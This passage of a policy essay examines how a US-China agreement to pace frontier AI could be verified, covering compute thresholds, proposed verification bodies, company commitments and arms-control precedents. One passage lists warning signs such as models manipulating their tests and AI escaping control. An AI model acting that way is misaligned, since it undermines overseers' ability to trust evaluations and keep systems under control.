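All these requirements assume that the treaty's limit stays fixed, but such a limit becomes less effective as algorithms and training data improve, because developers can then build more capable models with the same compute. Scher and colleagues expect some of this improvement to happen before their agreement could enter into force.

A high limit leaves the most room for such gains. Two of the four complete proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set their ban at 10^27 FLOP. Both would require a license above 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator would still learn of the largest legal runs in advance.

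*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study from December 2025, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer can match an existing model with 1/6 of the compute after one year and 1/216 after three. The MIRI draft uses an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives 1/27 after three years. The table applies both rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, using the chips from the first section.

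| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability, at sixfold a year | Chips for a one-year run, at sixfold | Chips for a one-year run, at threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 220 | 880 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 | 290 |

At the sixfold rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fall below even the MIRI draft's ban threshold within three years. A developer who stayed just under that threshold of 10^24 FLOP in three years' time could train a model that would take about 2 × 10^26 now, twice the limit that states A and B agreed on in the first section. Searching for hidden sites would become hopeless even sooner. Satellites reliably find data centers of about 10,000 chips, but after three years, 37 chips in a single rack could train today's 10^26 FLOP model in a year. After about three and a half years, one unmonitored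 cluster of 16 chips could do the same.

The parties could lower the limits. Under the MIRI draft, in an emergency the head of the technical body could do so immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change. But to give the same protection after three years of sixfold annual gains, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than a tenth of one. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

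This is their main argument for restricting research. If researchers stopped finding better algorithms, the threshold would stay effective. If the restrictions only reduced the gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 3.4 over three years instead of 216. Progress also sometimes comes in leaps that an average hides. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar leap during the agreement could undo several years of threshold-setting with little warning.

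The calculation may exaggerate the danger from very small clusters. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter argued that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a method that cuts the compute a large developer needs by a factor of six might save much less for someone with 37 chips. Another commenter expected researchers to discover an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough, and that discovery would make any agreement based on counting chips unworkable.

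Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress while letting the amount of compute grow. This suits verification, because algorithms spread to hidden projects more easily than chips do. But the plan also requires developers to publish their methods, so a secret project could use every improvement the open projects made. The same commenter wanted only vetted researchers to have such knowledge, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. A participant replied that if those researchers found an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would know it and either could run it in secret. A third proposal in the discussion would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve more freely, which its supporter thought might gain 15 to 30 years.

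A treaty could instead limit what models can do, as Plan A's ceiling does, rather than the compute used to train them. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer this kind of limit, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An inspector could therefore discover a violation only after the dangerous model existed, and would need tests good enough to recognize it.

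## Has anyone taken responsibility for verification?

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement to the US government. They wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and the number later passed 1,300.

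*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists some of the senior signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count from that first evening, which found 546 signatures from Anthropic (roughly 10 percent of its employees), 350 from OpenAI (roughly 3 percent), and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind (roughly 2 percent). Elon Musk's AI business at SpaceX was conspicuously missing.

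The signatories explained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Parties to a joint slowdown would presumably want to check on one another, so tools for pacing would likely include verification, though the statement does not use the word. The tools would also include ways to measure how fast AI is improving, and perhaps a legal power to order a slowdown. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that would make a slowdown verifiable and binding on everyone at the same time. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote separately that transparency would not be enough and that work on verifiable international coordination was urgent.

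According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories disagree with one another. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but wanted a plan for one, and thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. An engineer would need to know which of these to prepare for, because they call for different checks.

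Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other laboratories and the open-source community. Anthropic said its own research had pointed to the need for such tools. Ransohoff's test for ownership is whether someone excellent believes the problem is theirs to solve. Neither company met it, because both supported giving the job to the US government and offered to help.

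### What the companies have agreed to

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He called this the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

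Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. In its October update on independent evaluators, it reported that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations, but it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

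An evaluator who works inside a company could notice an undeclared training run that no satellite would detect. But this arrangement would do little for states A and B. The company chooses the evaluators and decides what they may see, and they have no access to a defense ministry's data centers. If A were the United States and B were China, China would also have to trust an American nonprofit's account of what an American company was doing. Amodei leaves agreements with authoritarian governments to the last step of his plan. He assigns that step to the US and other democratic governments, and asks them to take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously. Anthropic has therefore accepted responsibility for making its own promises checkable, a much smaller task than verifying a treaty.

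Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for legislation, including audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. An inspector enforcing a speed limit would need to know how much of a company's compute went into research.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports, ideally with government support. He argues that almost any restriction on research needs this accounting, even one that doesn't mention compute, because a company could otherwise evade the restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

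Small errors in these reports could matter a great deal. If a company with a million chips reported that 60 percent of them served customers when the true figure was 55 percent, the 50,000 misreported chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight weeks. (The percentages are invented, and the chip speed is the one used in the first section.) An auditor who relied on the company's own records might well miss an error of that size.

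On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive and wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

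Twelve days earlier, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected to the industry regulating itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection applies to verification too, even if Amodei is sincere. A company that helps design its own audit can influence what the auditors measure, and its investors may punish it for a bad result.

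In early September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify independently. The signatories did not want this to replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. Less than six weeks earlier, in July, company employees had turned to the government because no company could slow down alone. This looks like the bystander effect that Ransohoff describes, except that each side has at least told the other that the problem exists.

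### A consortium to make the technology ready

The Institute for Progress (IFP) took up the employees' request in August. IFP found that no organization had a mandate to make sure verification technology could be deployed if governments needed it soon. It proposed an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would lead together with industry.

The consortium would first decide what its members want to be able to verify and by what date. It would then plan the technologies needed, give grants to technical teams, and track whether the work was on schedule. It would also advise American diplomats on what they could realistically offer to let others check. This is close to Ransohoff's idea of an owner, and IFP mentions her "general manager" model as one way to set up the consortium without government involvement.

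IFP nevertheless thinks the US government will probably be crucial, because rival AI companies may not cooperate closely without it. Officials also know better than engineers which limits an international agreement might contain, and their participation from the beginning would give people more confidence in the results.

| Part of the plan | What it would provide | Who would run or pay for it |
|---|---|---|
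| Testbeds | AI hardware on which teams can build devices and try to break them | AIVEC, with hardware from AI and cloud companies |
| Small prizes | Solutions to well-defined technical problems | AIVEC and CAISI, with money from philanthropists |
| Grand challenge | Teams that try to cheat on mock agreements and catch one another | AIVEC and CAISI, with donated hardware |
| Pilot data center | A complete design that works at a reasonable cost | AIVEC, with industry and nonprofits |
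| Prototype program | Working systems that protect companies' secrets and resist attack | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Basic research | The science behind new methods | The National Science Foundation (NSF) |

Testbeds matter because small teams cannot afford the hardware. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. IFP does not estimate the cost of the pilot data center, but it cites RAND's estimate that a different facility, designed to protect model weights from theft, would cost $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and roughly $300 million for a full-sized version.

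The small prizes would suit problems such as recognizing training from a data center's power use, or speeding up zero-knowledge proofs. IFP cites ZPrize as a precedent, an industry competition that paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average improvements ranged from about twofold to elevenfold, and one category improved 150-fold. Even a 150-fold improvement on the millionfold slowdown in the August experiments would leave a proof taking more than 6,000 times as long as the computation it covered, so prizes would have to produce several such gains or reward kinds of proof that need less computation.

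The grand challenge is the most original part. Each team would receive a cluster drawing less than a megawatt, enough for several hundred chips, and would run real AI work on it. The teams would then make mock agreements with one another, for example to do only inference or not to run a particular model. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. National AI institutes and companies could enter.

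Designers have lacked an opponent who gains from their mistakes, and this would give them one. IFP concedes that no contest could match what an intelligence service would attempt against a real treaty. It also expects some rules to be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one that allowed reinforcement learning only when the purpose was to make a model safer.

DARPA would build prototypes because companies see no product in them yet. IFP cites Project Vela, in which the same agency, then called ARPA, developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. The NSF could pay for basic research through its X-Labs program, to which it has already allocated $1.5 billion over ten years. A tenth of that would be $15 million a year, about equal to the previous section's rough guess for the whole field, and would not need new money from Congress.

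AIVEC would not search for undeclared data centers. IFP gives that task to the intelligence agencies, much as they track nuclear material and pass what they learn to the IAEA. This is probably unavoidable, since no consortium that includes private companies will run spy satellites. So even under IFP's plan, AIVEC would be responsible for monitoring known chips and the intelligence agencies for finding hidden ones, and somebody in the White House would have to coordinate them.

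By early December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had founded AIVEC, opened its prizes or begun building its pilot data center. DARPA and the NSF may have started related work without announcing it. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey from December 1, David (in Somerville) (2026), a non-expert, still judged that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. Four months is too short to call the plan a failure, particularly for a public-private body that would need agreements with several competing firms.

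### American agencies and Congress

CAISI is the most obvious candidate within the US government because it already tests AI models and deals with the companies that make them. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also runs the NIST AI Consortium, which is easy to confuse with IFP's proposal. One of the consortium's task groups covers "Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation", where verification means determining whether an AI system meets its design requirements. A model could meet those requirements even if its developer had trained it in breach of a treaty.

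The consortium shows that NIST can bring companies together on technical standards. But to take responsibility for treaty verification, CAISI would need a different assignment, engineers who understand data centers, and some connection to the people who would negotiate with China. The larger budget that IFP proposed would help with the first two.

In Congress, the word "verification" appears in the debate over the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling. At a June 2025 hearing, a sponsor of the bill explained that it would require "location verification on advanced AI chips" (U.S. Congress, 2025). IFP wanted Congress to pass the bill and the Commerce Department to build a register from chipmakers' sales records. Such a register would be useful under a treaty, but the act would not make anyone responsible for using it to verify one.

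### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met twice in the autumn of 2026. IFP had hoped that talks on AI risks planned for September would cover which verification technologies the United States and China might use, and whether they would inspect each other or rely on a third party. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at their Washington meeting that month, the leaders agreed to create a channel for AI safety. Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to continue.

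A hotline is worth having because a quick warning can calm a crisis. But it relies on the country that had the accident to report it truthfully, and verification is for cases where the other side might lie. The officials who would later have to negotiate inspections could still get to know each other by using the hotline regularly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules there that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

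That last promise would be very hard to check. Whether a person has to approve a strike may depend on a software setting that an army can change in minutes, and an inspector would have to see inside the weapon to confirm the setting. Leaders may find such promises easy to make because they are hard to check, but the promises can still influence how armies train and what they buy.

Trump rejects global regulation, which is a problem for everyone who has assigned the job to Washington, because his government has little reason to develop the means of enforcing rules it opposes. It might still pay for research as a precaution, or to learn more about Chinese data centers, and IFP chose its recommendations partly so that they would be useful even if nobody ever signs an agreement.

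Xi's appeals for coordination do not amount to taking responsibility for verification either. Chinese companies joined voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Chinese researchers contributed to the joint paper on verification published in November 2026. It is difficult to judge from outside how much the Chinese government itself is doing. Neither its engineers nor American intelligence agencies would have reason to publicize any work on how to inspect the other country's data centers.

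### Britain, the United Nations and Australia

IFP also wants national AI institutes to work together on verification. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, already belong to an international network of such institutes, and IFP wants it to cooperate with China's. Britain's AI Security Institute is a member and could enter a team in the grand challenge. IFP's plan gives no role to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research much as DARPA does, but an American think tank's plan is weak evidence of what the British government intends. A national institute that tested devices, or an agency that funded them, would be handling only part of the problem unless it also took responsibility for whatever others had left undone.

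The United Nations has the best claim to be neutral. Its Scientific Advisory Board set out the options for verification in 2025, and on September 23, 2026, Sam Altman briefed the Security Council at a meeting on AI and international security. The briefing did not commit anyone to building anything. The Council can impose obligations on states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could not make either of them accept inspectors. The UN could one day host an inspectorate if its members agreed on what the inspectors would be allowed to see.

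The most detailed case for a smaller country as verifier comes from Australia. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that a country without frontier AI companies would be more credible in the role, because it would have no company to favor and little use for a rival's secrets. The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral, so it recommends that Australia contribute to a multilateral body.

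Australia has relevant experience, but the precedent is only partly encouraging. In 1996, when a single state could block the nuclear test ban treaty in negotiations, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the facilities that monitor for nuclear tests, the third most of any country. However, the treaty has still not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Australia's location also helps detect explosions in remote oceans, but it would not help detect an AI training run in Nevada or Inner Mongolia.

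Australia has a small version of the global institutional gap. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office knows how to verify nuclear and chemical agreements, while the country's new AI Safety Institute works with AI developers but has no explicit verification mandate. The Lowy Institute observes that nothing connects the two bodies. It wants the government to fund a joint research program open to universities, startups and data center operators.

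Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million for its first four years, or roughly US$5 million a year, which would buy one advanced server rack and leave little for salaries. Australia could contribute more cheaply by letting researchers install equipment in some of its 160 data centers. The article suggests testing whether power use reveals AI training. IFP thinks this may already be easy when the operator isn't hiding anything, so the useful experiments would be those where the operator tries to make the meter readings misleading.

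### Philanthropic funders

Private donors can begin without a treaty or an act of Congress. The Future of Life Institute comes closest to taking responsibility for verification. It initiated the Berkeley workshop, and two of its own people took part, including James Petrie of the FlexHEG papers, but initiating a workshop doesn't necessarily make it responsible for the result. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* also lists workshop participants from small technical groups such as TamperSec and Forall R&D.

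A donor could go further by appointing one person to run the technical program, as Frontier's founders did for carbon removal. IFP considers this possible, and adds that a new wave of American philanthropy might pay for some of the research it assigns to the NSF. That person could order prototypes and keep a list of neglected problems, but could not make AI companies open their data centers and would have no authority to make promises to China.

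### Who inspected under past treaties

Past arms control agreements give some indication of who would eventually use the technology. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 such agreements from 1959 to 2015 for *Who Watches?*, an April 2026 research sprint project hosted on Uppsala University's website. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, the parties themselves ran 58, or 95 percent.

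| Who carried out the checks | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| A body that the treaty created | 5% for both kinds of body together | 26% |
| An existing outside body | (included above) | 21% |

International bodies were more important when one party suspected another of cheating. They carried out 9 of the 13 "challenge" verifications in the data, although they ran only 21 percent of all mechanisms. They also tended to have access to whole areas, while the parties' own inspectors looked closely at particular items. An international body might therefore be better suited to searching for hidden data centers than to routinely checking declared ones.

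The figures come from a short project and warrant some caution. They count mechanisms, so a treaty with ten kinds of inspection counts ten times as much as a treaty with one. They also cover only agreements that governments managed to conclude. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of laboratories, but they measured a different relationship, in which two states inspect each other. Those states cannot fine each other the way a regulator can fine a company in its own country.

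For a first agreement between the United States and China, the data still point toward two national inspection services, perhaps with an international body added later. Each government would then be responsible for its half of the verification. Cankaya's design for data centers would suit this arrangement, but both halves would be in the same building, so both sides would have to accept the shared equipment and the procedure for handling faults.

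IFP acknowledges that American involvement in developing the equipment could make other governments trust it less. It would ideally include those governments, or at least let them observe, but thinks starting quickly probably matters more. That is reasonable for testbeds and early prototypes, which engineers can later discard. But Chinese engineers would need to take part before the design was final for any device that China would have to let into its data centers, and a consortium led by an American agency can't do that work for them.

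## Is missing verification what prevents an agreement?

The record suggests that finishing the verification equipment may not be enough to bring about an AI agreement. Rivals seldom accept a burdensome limit that they cannot check, but they have also turned down limits that they could check. Some supporters of verification go further and give technology most of the credit for nuclear arms control. According to Center for Humane Technology's *We need AI treaties*, rivals could not trust one another's promises until somebody had built tools to count warheads and to tell whether a nuclear device was for a weapon or a power plant. Amodo makes much the same claim.

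The case for starting work early does not need the stronger claim. It runs as follows:

1. States will not accept costly limits on AI unless they can check one another.
2. Adequate checks do not yet exist.
3. They will take years to build.
4. The political opportunity for an agreement may be short.
5. So people should work on the checks before the opportunity comes.

Suppose the checks take three years to build, and leaders' willingness to sign lasts only 18 months. Engineers who start when leaders become willing will finish 18 months too late, but if they start two years earlier, they will finish with six months to spare.

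### Limits that needed no inspectors

A state that holds back alone may fall behind. Wagman (2026) therefore concludes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Wagman once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority.

States do make promises without verification when they give up little by doing so. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and incident channel Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 came with no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan classes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that may prevent misunderstandings but leave both countries free to develop what they like.

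States have also accepted real limits without admitting inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers capped the size and total tonnage of their large warships. Coe and Vaynman show that governments were content to rely on spies and newspapers, because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, since an aircraft factory could switch quickly from civilian to military production. The nearest AI equivalent to the warship limits would be a cap on very large data centers, which satellites can find. A limit on what the data centers compute, like the one between states A and B, is closer to the case of the aircraft factory.

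States need some way to detect cheating before they accept a burdensome limit, but detection does not always require the other side's cooperation. Verifying a FLOP limit would require it, and the necessary devices are still prototypes.

### Is politics the real obstacle?

Panda and McKeon grant that the available technology sometimes held back nuclear verification. But they consider the main obstacles political, both within countries and between them, and expect the same for AI.

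Recent events support them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, although both countries had long known how to count each other's warheads. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear buildup as key reasons the treaty was not replaced.

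Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes the more specific charge that Plan A's designers treat a shared fear as if it were a bargain both sides could accept. To attract China, Plan A offers access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. These are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But if a deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control, and a network tap would not change that preference.

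Friedman also notes that Plan A gives individual estimates of 3 to 15 percent for its chance of happening. It also estimates a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement, if it did happen, would fail or be badly weakened in its first ten years. Together these figures imply about a 2 to 8 percent chance that the agreement happens and remains largely intact for a decade.

Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to let anyone monitor its AI work. The superpowers, by contrast, based some of their agreements partly on accepting that each could destroy the other.

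*Verification for International AI Governance* argues that better verification lets leaders consider deals they would otherwise have to rule out, as new ways of verifying missiles did before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). The Oxford team does not claim that better verification is enough. They write that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without the political will to build and install the equipment.

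Coe and Vaynman also argue that much of the domestic opposition to arms control comes from problems with monitoring. In their account, hawks in one country object because the other refuses inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. If engineers could make such inspections safe for the inspected country, some of this opposition might disappear too.

Their theory applies less well to AI, however, because it assumes states spend on arms only to gain power, so two rivals always save something by agreeing not to arm. AI also earns money and has many civilian uses, and a state that limits it gives up those benefits. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar problem in a footnote. The interwar powers could have made limits on armies easier to verify by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic loss might have been too great. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) treats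 this conflict between curbing military uses and keeping civilian ones as a general dilemma for arms control.

*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants in the Berkeley workshop also reached no clear consensus on how far tested, ready-to-install verification would change leaders' decisions. People who favor racing ahead while admitting that it is reckless usually argue that rivals would race anyway, and verification would directly address that argument. But governments currently seem to think the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks, and participants did not expect verification alone to change that.

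The best historical evidence that technology can make an agreement possible comes from two attempts to limit American and Soviet strategic weapons. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which had made it possible to monitor missile silos without inspectors. But the Soviet arsenal had also nearly caught up with the American one by 1972, so the Soviet Union gave up less by accepting a limit.

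Political will is probably scarcer than technology in late 2026, with an American president who rejects global rules on AI. This hardly weakens the case for early research, which the critics also support. Friedman calls it a sensible investment, and Panda and McKeon advise preparing the technical work now even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. The critics differ from Plan A's supporters mainly over what else to do. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

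### A pact built on warning signs

Wagman would narrow the political bargain. She does not expect the United States and China to agree on values, surveillance, military uses, or a permanent limit on how fast AI is developed. But neither country gains if AI systems escape control or help someone cause a biological disaster. She therefore proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appear.

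Her possible signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and sharp gains in dangerous biological or cyber abilities. She also lists unusual growth in compute use and development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

This pact would probably be easier to sign than a FLOP limit, because neither side would have to slow down immediately, but in most respects it would be harder to verify. B might notice a surge in A's compute from outside, but would have to look inside A's laboratories to learn how much research the AI was doing or how a model behaved in tests. A could also avoid seeing a warning sign by not running the test for it. Wagman acknowledges that Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators address the problem inside a company but not between rival states.

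### The transparency dilemma

A state can nearly always prove its honesty by letting the other side look everywhere, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse such inspections because inspectors would see more than evidence of violations.

They set this out in a model of two states. In the terms used so far, A might cheat and B monitors. During any period, a secret effort by A succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, B detects it with probability τ. Either outcome ends the deal, and A loses the benefits of the deal, S. Success would gain A an amount G, and the attempt costs k. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, A stays honest if

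[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of success is 20 percent, the gain is 10, the cost is 0.4 and the deal is worth 4 to A. B then needs only a 25 percent chance of detecting the effort in each period. If the gain doubles to 20, B needs an 87.5 percent chance. B has to monitor more closely when A could gain more by cheating.

But looking closely also gives B information that would help it attack A or win an arms race. Beyond some point, B would gain more from exploiting what it had learned than from keeping the deal, so A will not open up that far. An agreement is possible only if A can safely allow enough openness to deter it from cheating.

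Iraq, for example, had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

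The history of the INF treaty is more encouraging. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept it either, because Soviet inspectors would see secret radar and stealth technology. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans suggested continuous inspection at a single factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. The treaty needed both the new procedure and the Soviet leaders' change of mind about secrecy.

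### Model weights, algorithms and private checks

AI makes the dilemma worse in one respect, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while an inspector who learns how a missile works still has to build one. Limits on outgoing data can protect large weight files, but they do little to protect a training method that fits on a few pages. The country with the better methods also has more to lose from an inspection, so the two sides may disagree about how much access is fair.

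A's compliance records would also reveal other things. Daley points out that repeated reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable A's computing is. B could combine these with satellite images, scientific publications and information about hiring. B could also store the data and analyze them years later with better AI, so A has to guess what B might eventually infer from the records A hands over today.

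Privacy-preserving computation is the most promising answer. It would let A run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to B without revealing the data, as an article in Lawfare explains. The Oxford report describes two ways to do this, one using the security features of existing chips and the other using devices much like network taps. In both, a neutral data center would check A's data against earlier hashes, and B would receive only the verdict. In theory this would remove the dilemma. The Oxford team expects any real system to fall short, but thinks serious approximations are possible.

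Even a perfect version would protect only the contents of the computation. B would still need to know where A's data centers are and how many chips they hold. Someone would also have to inspect the equipment for tampering, and cryptography cannot hide what that person sees inside the building. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let A check what B has collected. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

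Planning is part of the remedy. Coe and Vaynman find that inspections are more dangerous where a state keeps other secrets at the same site, so the Oxford team recommends building AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. A government can do this at little cost only before it builds a data center.

A neutral inspector could also help by telling B only whether A was complying. But both sides would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it, as American spies did with the inspectors in Iraq.

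### Did nuclear research come before agreement?

Evidence on timing usually comes from nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Efforts to limit nuclear tests are especially useful because research and diplomacy went on side by side for decades.

The US Defense Department's research agency started Project Vela in 1959, four years before the first test ban, to detect nuclear explosions underground, in the atmosphere and in space. The project paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs. By 1963 the research had not settled the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, and the two governments banned tests everywhere except underground. The first Vela satellites went up in October 1963, the month the treaty took effect.

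Research therefore began before the agreement, but leaders did not wait for it to finish. They agreed to a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors, and both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years. Missing verification narrowed the treaty but did not prevent it. Something similar could happen with AI if two governments in a hurry limited only very large data centers.

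In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1988 the United States still had not ratified it, partly because its officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment that year, scientists from both countries measured an American explosion in Nevada in August and a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

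In this case, the political agreement came 14 years before the experiment, and the experiment helped make the signed treaty binding. But relations had already improved by 1988. The two countries had signed the INF Treaty the previous December, and it is hard to imagine either one inviting the other's scientists to a test site in 1983.

The Group of Scientific Experts is the clearest case of technical work done before an agreement. Daley recounts that the group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the verification system of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The group's work could not, however, make governments ratify the treaty.

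### How long the work takes and how long leaders will wait

Two decades would be far too long for AI, as Daley says, but some parts of the work could be done faster. The Oxford team thinks that engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort, but that new features inside chips would take several years. American and Soviet negotiators found a workable inspection procedure for the INF treaty during talks that lasted about two years. The premise that checks take years to build is therefore much weaker for simple devices and inspection rules than for a complete system that has survived hostile testing and that both countries trust.

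It is even less certain how long a political opening would last. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, explains that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Such moments are hard to predict and may pass quickly. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that states had reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, so good relations are not essential.

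Public opinion could also help make an agreement possible. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from around early October in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. But people who want slower AI may not accept Chinese inspectors in the United States. Relations between the two governments are also fragile. In November, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said that new American chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could strain those relations.

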